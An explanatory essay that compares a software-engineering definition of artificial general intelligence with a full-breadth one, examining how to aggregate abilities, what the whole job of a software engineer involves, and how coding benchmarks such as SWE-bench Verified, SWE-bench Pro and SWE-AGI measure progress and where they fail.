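# Two definitions of artificial general intelligence: end-to-end software engineering and the full range of human cognition

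## The two definitions and the parts they are made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is roughly as general as a human mind. It could do many kinds of mental work, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by years and sometimes decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Under the software-engineering definition, AGI arrives when AI can do the whole job of a software engineer without human help. Under the full-breadth definition, it arrives when AI can do everything human minds can do, including things very few people have ever done, such as forming a new physical theory or founding a new style of music. A system that meets the full-breadth definition also meets the software-engineering one, because human minds can write software, but a system that can do a software engineer's job may not meet the full-breadth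 definition.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke in Davos at a session called The Day After AGI. According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end".

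Hassabis gave a longer timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He said he was still "on the same kind of timeline", and later in the session spoke of five to ten years. He argued that code and mathematics are easier to automate partly because someone can verify the output, whereas a chemist may have to run an experiment to learn whether a compound behaves as predicted. He also said that coming up with a question or theory is "much much harder" than solving an existing problem. He called it the highest level of scientific creativity and suspected that current systems still lacked one or two ingredients.

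Minton Beddoes asked Amodei about the forecast that a model would be able to do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate, across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. He replied that this would not turn out to be "that far off". He described coding as a means of reaching that level, not as the definition of AGI. Models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which speeds up the work again. Amodei named parts of this self-improvement loop that AI may not be able to speed up, such as chip manufacture and the time a model takes to train.

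The end points Amodei and Hassabis describe are about equally broad, and they disagree mostly about how AI will get there. Amodei said the difference in their timelines "comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Hassabis called the full closing of the loop an unknown, and added that in some domains it may take AGI itself to close it. If so, automated coding alone cannot get AI to the end point in those domains.

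*AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei told a Davos audience that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, a much firmer claim than "might" and "most, maybe all". The article also gives Hassabis's full-breadth definition, from a separate talk that week, of a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of "the scientists and artists we admire".

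### Who uses software engineering as the threshold

Few people explicitly advocate the software-engineering definition. The nearest thing to a manifesto is Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay in which the venture-capital firm declares that AGI has arrived and gives coding agents (AI programs that plan, write and test code over many steps) as the first example. But the essay uses coding agents only as evidence of AGI, which it defines more vaguely as "the ability to figure things out", and its main demonstration is an agent that finds a job candidate in 31 minutes. Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, comes closer to the software-engineering definition. In a post that the round-up *claude codes* reproduces, he calls Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, running in the company's coding tool, "basically AGI", but he is describing one product and gives no general criterion.

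In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd reports that more and more people on social media were making the same claim about coding tools in early 2026. He argues that they are wrong because current systems, though better than nearly everyone at some cognitive tasks, are worse than nearly everyone at others, such as running a project that lasts more than a couple of days. He still puts automated coding at the top of his list of developments to watch, because it leads towards automated AI research and would bring in revenue to pay for more of it. The forecasting group AI Futures Project similarly treats its Automated Coder milestone as a step towards several larger ones.

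The software-engineering threshold therefore serves mostly as a stand-in. The most similar formal definition is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It is one of eight definitions listed there, and it counts a system as AGI when it can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. The researchers say language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked. Software engineering is a large part of AI research and development, and the part outsiders can most easily observe. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. A forecaster who dates AGI by progress in coding is usually predicting both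 that AI will soon be able to do software engineering and that other capabilities will quickly follow.

The term "AGI" originally referred to generality rather than to either of these definitions. Todd credits the researcher Ben Goertzel with introducing it around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the community behind it to the lean years of AI research in the 1990s. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". On this older view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition falls between the other two because it requires far more than software engineering but excludes abilities nobody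 pays for. The word "most" also allows a system to qualify even if it can't do some occupations at all.

### The parts of an operational definition

An operational definition specifies what someone must observe for a term to apply. "As intelligent as a human" does not do that. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats the phrase as a sociological comparison and points out that people differ enormously and that nobody has fixed the tasks, the way to combine abilities, or the resources each side may use. A usable definition has to settle at least seven things.

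The first two parts are the tasks and the people. Hassabis's "all" leaves open whether physical abilities count, but on the Davos panel he said that he includes robotics in AGI, which most cognitive definitions leave out. The comparison class, meaning the humans the AI is measured against, matters just as much. Beating a randomly chosen adult at tax law is easy and not very interesting, since, as Todd remarks, employers hire specialists. He cites a scale from Google DeepMind researchers that distinguishes between the 50th percentile of skilled people, the 90th percentile, and all humans. The standard also depends on the tools people can use, since a mathematician with algebra software is much harder to beat than the same mathematician with a pencil.

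Reliability is easy to forget because human job descriptions seldom state it. A coding agent that succeeds half the time may be a good assistant but far too unreliable to replace an engineer. For peak abilities, it is harder to decide how much reliability to require. Einstein did not produce a new theory of gravity on most attempts, so requiring a 90% success rate would disqualify the people whose achievements define the standard, but a single success could be luck.

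Autonomy is how much of the work the AI must do without a person. Amodei describes engineers who no longer write code but still edit it and "do the things around it". An AI that works end to end would have to do those things too. A definition can also limit cost and time. An AI that matches an engineer at a hundred times the salary has the ability in one sense, but it would be too expensive for employers to use. One of Todd's milestones is doing most remote work for no more than a skilled human costs.

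Last, a definition must specify whether the capability only has to exist or has to be in use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; businesses build it into products and routines; and its effects appear in productivity or employment. They note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains came two to four decades later. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but forecasters still have to specify which stage they are predicting.

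The table lists the seven parts of each definition as its users tend to mean them. It leaves a part unspecified where the usual statements of the definition do not cover it.

| Part | Software-engineering definition | Full-breadth definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | The whole job of a software engineer, including the work around the code | Everything human minds can do, peak abilities included; Hassabis adds robotics |
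| Comparison class | A working software engineer, seniority unstated | The best people in each field, including historical figures |
| Aggregation rule | None across abilities: only the one job counts | In effect the lowest score, since "all" allows no exceptions |
| Required reliability | High enough to do without a human checker, by implication | Unstated, and hard to state for rare achievements |
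| Autonomy | Full: no human help | Unstated, though choosing one's own question implies a good deal |
| Limits on cost and time | Unstated | Unstated |
| Existence or deployment | Usually existence | Existence |

### How the aggregation rule changes the verdict

The aggregation rule turns many scores into one verdict. For example, suppose a system takes tests of ten abilities, each marked out of 100. It scores 95 on nine of them, including software engineering, and 10 on the tenth.

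The same system, with nine scores of 95 and one of 10, can count as AGI or not depending on how it is judged. Someone who looks only at software would call it AGI because it scores 95 there. Its average is (9 × 95 + 10) / 10 = 86.5, which is above a pass mark of 80 but below one of 90. If the lowest score decides, the system gets 10 and falls far short.

There is a whole range of rules between the average and the lowest score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes them with one formula, the generalised mean. Raise each score *s* to a power *p*, average the results over the *n* abilities, and undo the power:

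M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores, take the tenth root), and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* goes to negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The smaller *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The system in the example gets 86.5 with the ordinary average, about 76 with the geometric mean, about 51 with the harmonic mean and 10 when only the lowest score counts.

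Real scores can fall much faster. Fourati took the scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had given two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5 averages 58. That falls to 50 at *p* = 0.5, to 16 with the geometric mean, and to roughly zero with the harmonic mean, mainly because GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories. The 16 needs some caution because any zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on how tiny that number is.

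Fourati proposes averaging the curve over *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. The argument for strictness is that abilities depend on one another. Human reasoning needs working memory, and a complex machine often runs only as well as its weakest component. He does not use the lowest score alone, because it would not change until the worst ability improved, however much the others did. An ordinary average gives too little weight to improvement in the worst ability. When Fourati simulates a GPT-5 whose memory score rises from 0 to 30 with nothing else changed, the average rises only three points, though this might be the difference between an assistant that forgets everything and one that does not.

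Fourati also finds it encouraging that the score of 24 is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on two different tests share no unit and the similarity could easily be a coincidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises the same problem for adding up scores in general, since a five-point gain in law need not be the same amount of improvement as a five-point gain in mathematics, even if both scales run from zero to one. Weighting the scores equally does not solve this problem. The lowest-score rule also has it, because someone still has to decide that a 10 for memory is worse than a 40 for vision.

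In one respect, the example makes the software-engineering definition look better than it should, because it lists software engineering as one ability among ten when it is a job that draws on several. If the weak tenth ability were learning from experience over weeks, the 95 for software would be suspicious, since an engineer who forgot the codebase every evening would not keep the job for long. A test of short, self-contained programming tasks could still produce that 95. The software-engineering definition is narrow if someone measures only such tasks, and fairly broad if they measure the whole job.

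### Which parts each definition leaves vague

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, offers a way to grade definitions of AGI. The June 2026 preprint marks a definition low, partial or high on five criteria and refuses to add the marks up:

- whether competent judges could turn it into a test and agree on the outcome
- whether it requires breadth, over domains that someone fixed in advance or under conditions the system was not prepared for
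- whether it says what role autonomy plays
- whether it names its standard of comparison precisely enough to test
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time

OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five. The preprint grades neither the software-engineering nor the full-breadth definition, so the marks below come from applying its published rules, and another reader might differ by a grade on some of them. Aguilera Briones concedes that no independent raters have yet tried the scheme.

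The software-engineering definition gets a partial mark for testability, since one can give a system the job and observe the result, though people will disagree about where the job ends. It does poorly on breadth because it requires only one occupation, which, however varied, doesn't establish generality. It gets a partial mark for autonomy because "without human help" is a clear requirement but leaves open whether the person who says what the software is for counts as help. The comparison with a working engineer also gets a partial mark, because a new graduate and a principal engineer are very different standards. Stability is partial at best. As AI takes over writing code, the human job shifts towards specification and review, which changes the meaning of a definition tied to "what software engineers do".

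The full-breadth definition has nearly the reverse profile. It requires all human cognitive abilities, but under the rules it gets only a partial mark for breadth because "all" is not a list, and anyone can extend it after seeing what a system can do. Its stability is low for the same reason. If AI forms a respectable new theory in chemistry, a sceptic may ask for one in physics. Tests can easily refute a claim of AGI, since one missing ability is enough, but no finite set of tests could confirm it. Proposals such as Hassabis's Einstein test, which would check whether an AI trained only on older knowledge makes a later discovery, each cover only one peak of human ability. The definition gets a partial mark for autonomy because forming one's own questions implies some independence, but the amount is unspecified. It also gets a partial mark for comparison because it names admired scientists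 and artists but gives no procedure for measuring anything against Mozart.

Adopting the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, which supplied the GPT-5 scores, would be an easy way to raise those marks. Aguilera Briones rates the scheme "high" for testability, breadth and comparison because it measures AI against a well-educated adult on ten abilities fixed in advance. But adopting it would change the definition as well as make it more precise, because the scheme leaves out the highest levels of human ability, which Hassabis requires.

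The preprint adds a separate audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from its verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the rule. It does not treat an interest as proof of error, but substantial sums can depend on the verdict. Public reporting indicates that, under the terms in force between OpenAI and Microsoft from 2019, OpenAI itself would make the initial decision on whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration, on which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights depended. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and ended the link between the remaining payments and technological milestones. They did not explain why in the published documents. Neither the software-engineering nor the full-breadth definition has a certifier, and the best-known people commenting on when each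 will be met run companies that sell AI.

Aguilera Briones designed these criteria for public verdicts, such as those that might trigger a contract or a regulation, and says he would weight them differently for other purposes. A definition is more useful for forecasting if it can be tied to a measured trend. The software-engineering definition has an advantage here because developers publish dated coding scores with almost every new model, and no comparable series exists for founding a style of music.

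## What end-to-end software engineering requires

Most published coding scores measure only one part of a software engineer's job. IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, the contents list of the profession's main reference work, divides the field into 18 areas. Writing code is one, and others include working out requirements, testing, running systems in daily use and dealing with the people who have a stake in them. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the university, complains that popular accounts reduce the job to "the undergrad programming part", which means implementing a small function from a specification.

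### From a complaint to a running system

The table lists the steps of the job in order. The last column refers to benchmarks in which a model has to fix a known bug in an existing program. For years, these were the usual way to test AI on realistic code.

| Stage | The engineer starts with | The engineer decides | The engineer delivers | Covered by a bug-fixing benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
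| Finding out what people want | A complaint, a request or a business goal | What the real problem is and what would solve it | A requirement someone can check | No, the task arrives in writing |
| Design | The requirement and the existing system | Which approach to take and what to give up for it | A plan, with reasons | Partly, where a fix leaves room for choice |
| Writing code | The plan and the existing code | How to carry out the plan in code that fits the rest | Changed code | Yes |
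| Testing | The code and the requirement | What could go wrong and how to detect it | Tests and their results | Partly, but the benchmark's makers supply the tests that count |
| Review | A colleague's change | Whether it is correct and belongs in the system | Approval or objections | No |
| Release | An approved change | When to release it, to whom first, and how to undo it | A new version in use | No |
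| Maintenance | A system in use while its surroundings change | What to update, rewrite or remove | A system that still works and that people still understand | Single fixes only |
| Repair after a failure | Alarms and complaints, usually incomplete | Whether to restore service or find the cause first | A working service, then an explanation | No |

Suppose a firm sells bookkeeping software, and a customer complains that the billing page is slow. The engineer does not yet know what to build. She asks when the page is slow and learns from the server logs that it takes eleven seconds to load because it fetches all 40,000 of the account's invoices each time. The customer opens the page once a month to see how much the company owes and almost never looks at old invoices. So she writes a requirement: the total and the latest fifty invoices must appear within two seconds, and the total must stay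 correct. She chose the two-second limit herself after talking to the support staff.

She could make the database search faster, load the invoices in batches, or store each customer's total in advance so the page doesn't have to add it up. Storing the total is fastest, but the stored figure may be a minute out of date, and a customer who has just paid might see the old debt and pay again. How much that matters depends on the customers, so she can't determine it from the code. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, a survey of what AI would need to do the job, point out that people's requests rarely mention such trade-offs and that models often fail to account for them. The engineer decides to store the total and refresh it whenever a payment arrives.

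Then she writes the code, perhaps eighty lines and a script that changes the database. The code has to follow unwritten conventions, such as which of the firm's functions to use for rounding money. Alex Gu told MIT that every company's code is "kind of different and unique", and in 2025 models often called functions that did not exist in the company's code. The remaining five of the eight stages involve no more coding apart from tests and small scripts.

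Testing starts with imagining where the software might fail, such as on refunds, invoices in two currencies, or an account with no invoices. The engineer also has to know the right answer in each case, which testers call the oracle problem. If the old page had always added up refunds wrongly, a new page that matched its totals would be wrong too. In *The Factory Model*, an essay on working with coding agents, the software engineer Osmani (2026) warns that tests an agent writes after the code tend to check what the code happens to do, whether or not it is right. Meta built a system in which an engineer describes the bugs that worry them, and a model plants such bugs and writes tests to catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of its tests, according to Gu and colleagues, but they still had to decide which kinds of bugs to test for.

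Gu and colleagues think AI can take over code review fairly easily because reviewing seldom requires complicated reasoning. That is plausible for checking style or spotting a missing test. But in this case, a colleague remembers that the year-end tax report reads the same database table and would break. Noticing that takes knowledge of the firm more than reasoning. Osmani expects review to get harder as agents improve, because their mistakes now look plausible enough for a casual reviewer to miss.

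The engineer avoids releasing the change at the end of the month, when everyone does their books. She gives it to one customer in a hundred first and keeps the old version ready to restore. Releasing it also involves setting up servers and permissions, which are small tasks, but mistakes in them can be serious. Gu and colleagues cite a trial in which models setting up a group of servers confused two kinds of access role and gave one role far more access than it needed.

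A year later, the tax rules change and the engineer has left. Before changing anything, someone has to find out why the firm stores totals. This kind of maintenance can be a large project. Gu and colleagues mention a team that spent a year moving its software to a new version of the programming language Scala. Then one night the process that refreshes the totals stops, so customers see old balances and some pay twice. The engineer on duty has only some alarms and a few angry messages to go on. He has to decide whether to bring back the old page at once or look for the cause. Afterwards, someone has to arrange refunds and prevent the failure from happening again.

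SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known coding benchmark, tests only a small part of the work in the billing case. According to Gradient Institute, it consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which people checked beforehand. The model receives the code and a written description of the problem, and has to produce a fix. In the billing case, the test would begin after the engineer had worked out what was wrong and end before her colleague saw the change. Gu and colleagues add that most coding benchmarks involve no human, so they can't measure whether a system asks questions when it should. Automated tests are also poor at measuring whether code is readable or a page is pleasant to use.

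### Four thresholds

The claim that AI can do software engineering may mean any of four things. The weakest is that AI writes most of the code, meaning that models produce more than half of the lines a company adds to its products over some period. A company can check this in its own records once it has decided how to count lines that a person later edited. In early 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that AI generated 70% to 90% of the company's code. Even when AI writes most of the code, people still have a great deal to do. An AI could write all eighty lines for the billing page and leave the other seven stages to the engineer. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that Claude did essentially all the tedious work while he thought about what to build next.

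A stronger claim is that AI completes specified tasks. A person chooses and describes the task, the AI returns a finished change, and the person accepts or rejects it. Fortune reports that Spotify engineers on their way to the office already message Claude Code to fix a bug or add a feature, then merge the result into the live product before they arrive. To show that AI has met this threshold in general, someone would give it a random sample of a firm's ordinary task requests, exactly as written, and count the changes that engineers accept without rewriting. They would have to set the required success rate beforehand and check some months later how many of the accepted changes had caused problems. The result would depend heavily on how well people write the requests. Osmani notes that when dozens of agents work from one ambiguous request, each goes wrong in a slightly different way.

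At the third threshold, AI does the whole job under human direction. A person says in ordinary language what they want, sets priorities and answers questions, and the AI handles all eight stages. This is close to what Gu and colleagues call high autonomy, where the AI works out which changes the user needs, writes and tests the code, and turns to a person only when necessary or for a final check. It matters a lot who that person is. Commenting on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a reader contrasted a programmer who plans a component and hands it to the AI with a manager who asks for a result and leaves the planning to the AI. The reader suggested finding out how many employees at small companies that successfully ship software had ever programmed.

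A more demanding test would be whether a person who cannot read code could run a product with paying customers for a year, with AI as the only engineer. Failures, security problems and costs would have to be no worse than at similar firms with human engineers. A successful launch after one week would be much weaker evidence, because maintenance and repair would hardly have begun.

The strongest of the four is the Automated Coder milestone, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI qualifies if the company would do at least as well with AI and no engineers as with engineers and no AI for coding.

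A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes the comparison more exact. If a present-day AI company replaced all its human coders with the AI, work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, and the AI could use at most 5% of the company's computing power. Without such a limit, an AI could qualify even if it used up the chips that the company's researchers need for their experiments. The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was much more demanding. It required an AI to match what the company could do with 30 times as many coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

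No company is likely to run this experiment, so forecasters have to rely on indirect signs. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Earlier that year Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had cut the time horizon he required from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because a new model impressed him. That is a big change, and the reason for it has little to do with what the job requires.

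The group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. The milestone corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times in its simpler model and 32 times in the median case of its full model. But a reader objected that speeding up programmers is different from working without them, and simple arithmetic supports this. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old pace, the work takes a twentieth of the time, a speed-up of 1 / 0.05 = 20. If that 5% is indispensable, however, the company still can't finish anything without its engineers.

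One reply in the discussion was that AI will take over the work gradually, so the speed-up shows how close AI is to doing all of it. The speed-up may be a reasonable way to forecast that milestone, but it cannot confirm that AI has reached it. Projects that succeed with no engineer involved would be much better evidence. The speed-up is also hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had language models estimate how long changes to one of OpenAI's public programs would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It treats the time saved as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

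Lay-offs and changes in job titles are even weaker signs. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's February 2026 prediction that the title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year. But people can keep doing the same work under another title, and companies lay off engineers for many reasons.

The Automated Coder is the strongest threshold in that it replaces a whole coding staff at a limited cost, but it applies only to AI companies, where researchers and managers stay on and tell the AI what they need. A system could meet that standard and still fail at the bookkeeping firm, where the requests come from customers who can't describe their problem. The software-engineering definition of AGI therefore also needs the breadth of the third threshold. It should count an AI as working "without human help" if the AI gets the same amount of direction as a human engineer, who receives instructions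 and can ask questions.

### Does the job require general intelligence?

The billing page also shows why someone might accept this one job as proof of AGI. The engineer interpreted a vague sentence, planned ahead, learned the firm's habits and weighed what different people wanted. None of those abilities is specific to software, so an AI that had them at a professional level could presumably learn most other office jobs, as a person could. Sequoia Capital makes a version of this argument when it calls coding agents generally intelligent because they work for hours, correct their own mistakes and decide what to do next.

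The argument is too quick, because using an ability in one job doesn't establish having it in general. An engineer needs enough tact to deal with a customer annoyed about a slow page, but a hospice nurse needs much more. Firms also divide up the work, and some engineers hardly ever speak to a customer.

A more serious reason for doubt is that software engineering might require general intelligence in people but not in machines. Something similar happened in chess. Strong human players use planning, judgement and imagination, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching an enormous number of positions, and it could do nothing outside chess.

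Some stages of software engineering resemble chess more than others. Chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and an undisputed result. Writing code that must pass a set of tests is a bit like that, but finding out what the customer wants is nothing like it. A machine with narrow abilities could plausibly master the coding and still do badly at the stages before and after it.

Even so, a machine may have substitutes for the general abilities a person uses. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI that learns poorly on the job might compensate with huge collections of files, regular model updates and training environments that developers build quickly for new tasks, though he was writing about AI research rather than ordinary software. If the AI needs more data than a person, it might learn from all its deployed copies at once. Companies can also change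 the job to suit the machine. Documenting and testing everything makes the work more like chess, with explicit rules and clear results. Osmani advises teams to ask whether a new engineer could understand their code from the documentation and past changes alone, because agents will struggle wherever the newcomer would.

Moving the AI to a different job would help to separate the two views. Testers could ask a system that has done all eight stages for a year to manage a hotel renovation by phone and email, giving it the handover a new employee would get but no further training. If it becomes competent about as quickly as a capable newcomer, that favours the view that the first job required general intelligence. If it fails until its developers build a training environment for hotel renovations, that favours the narrower explanation. But developers already train their models on many occupations,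 so success in the second job might come from separate practice at it, and outsiders would struggle to rule that out.

Another test, confined to software, would be to place the system in a firm with unusual private code, poor documentation and little test coverage, and compare how fast its mistakes and those of newly hired engineers decline over three months. If its mistakes decline as fast as theirs, narrow skill becomes a much less convincing explanation of its performance. If it improves only after the firm has written everything down, it has mastered an easier version of the job. Doing well on benchmarks that cover the middle stages of the work wouldn't show whether its skill is narrow.

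### What the definition is good for

The definition's great advantage is that people can observe the work. Companies keep dated records of changes, reviews and failures, so people can check claims about the first three thresholds within months or a year. The Automated Coder is harder to observe because it depends on a choice that no company has to make.

The job also matters economically, whether or not anyone calls the result AGI. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, process 95% of cash-machine transactions. Many companies keep their COBOL programs because rewriting them is difficult and risky. An AI that could safely rewrite them would be very valuable even if it could do nothing else.

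Software engineering also matters for AI research, but the AI Futures Project separates coding from research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder carries out experiments faster, but people may still have to decide which ones are worth doing.

The main weakness of end-to-end software engineering as a definition of generality is that it doesn't test any ability outside the job. An AI that meets it might be unable to teach a seven-year-old to read, get a patient to admit how bad her symptoms are, or write a good novel. The research firm Gartner predicts, in a short conference abstract, that vendors will soon sell "AGI-level" software engineering systems and that their claims will be "technically credible yet strategically misleading". The abstract gives little evidence for the forecast, but such claims could mislead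 buyers. Even if a vendor proved that its system does everything a software engineer does, a hospital that bought it would still have to find out whether it could do anything else.

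## How close AI systems are to doing software engineering end to end

AI systems can now build a program of several thousand lines in a few hours if someone gives them an exact specification and automatic tests. There is much less evidence that they can decide what to build or keep a product working for a year. Measurements range from tests on single bugs, which are easy to repeat, to records of work inside companies, which are closer to the real job but harder for outsiders to check.

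### Fixing known bugs

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each began as an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the project's programmers have since resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how models are tested. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, but never sees the tests that check its solution. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

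The original SWE-bench, from 2023, included many problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as the "Verified" set.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the remaining problems were the cause, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular solution. For example, the tests for one problem require a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a model can fix the bug and still fail. Other tests cover too much, such as one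 set that checks the fixes for three bugs when the description mentions only one.

These faults put a rough ceiling on the score. The faulty problems make up 59.4% of the 138 audited, which is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to distinguish between models of similar ability. The true ceiling could be lower, because the audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably.

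Some models did solve problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. A high score therefore reflects an unknown mixture of skill and memory.

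OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, taken from the history of feature changes in public and private projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation, which was less than five months old. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 to be broken.

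If models failed every broken task, they could not score much above 70%, so a score of 80.3% means they pass many of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests are too lenient and can pass an incomplete fix. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark. Models may also guess what an unfair test requires, or remember it. OpenAI found some memorised material in SWE-bench Pro too, though much less than in the older set. Because the faults raise the score on some tasks and lower it on others, adding 30 points for the broken tasks would be wrong.

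OpenAI sells coding models, but these audits are easier to believe because they undermined scores it had published. The underlying difficulty is that programmers wrote the issues and tests for one another. A maintainer, who decides which changes go into an open-source program, can ask what a vague report means, but the answer may be in a long discussion that the model never sees.

### Building a program from a specification

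*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on the larger task of building a program from an almost empty project. Its 22 programs include a ZIP file reader, a web page parser and an interpreter for part of the Python language. For each program, the agent receives the official standard that defines correct behaviour, a task description, a fixed list of functions to provide and a tenth of the tests. The agent has to design, write and check the program. After submitting it, the agent learns whether the program passed the hidden tests and can try again.

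The agents have to write in MoonBit, a programming language so new that there is little existing code to remember or copy. This addresses the main weakness of SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers published their own benchmark through the MoonBit project and have some interest in showing that the language suits AI. They estimate that the core of each program requires 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code and would take an experienced developer weeks or months. They did not time any developers, so the time estimate is rough.

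The table gives the number of programs that passed every hidden test in February 2026.

| Model | Easy (of 6) | Medium (of 8) | Hard (of 8) | All (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

GPT-5.3-Codex spent an average of 1.7 hours on each hard program. The models failed on different programs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the web-page parser and a solver for logic problems, both of which GPT-5.3-Codex failed to complete, so the four models together completed 21 of the 22. None completed the interpreter for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after 45 minutes, with 17.5% of the tests passing. GPT-5.2-Codex worked for 42 hours, wrote more than 33,000 lines and reached 97.7%, which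 still counted as a failure.

Many failures were as close to passing as that one. On the logic solver, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 4,295 of 4,312 tests. A human engineer with 17 failing tests would probably say the work was nearly done, and might release it with a list of known faults. Other attempts failed completely. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote almost 17,000 lines for the Python interpreter, and the result passed none of its 653 tests. Someone who could not read code would not have known how to fix it.

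Costs also varied widely. The ZIP reader cost about $1,017 with Claude Opus 4.6 and roughly $11 with GPT-5.3-Codex, although Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimates for OpenAI's models leave out some of the computation. Even the larger sum is far less than a developer earns in several weeks.

As the programs grew, the agents spent more of their effort reading code they had already written. On hard programs, reading and searching code made up between 41% and 65% of their recorded actions, while writing made up 13% to 25%. The researchers conclude that keeping a growing program coherent limits the agents more than producing code does. This limit matters for maintenance, where engineers mostly work on existing code, but SWE-AGI ends when the program passes, so it doesn't test how well agents make later changes.

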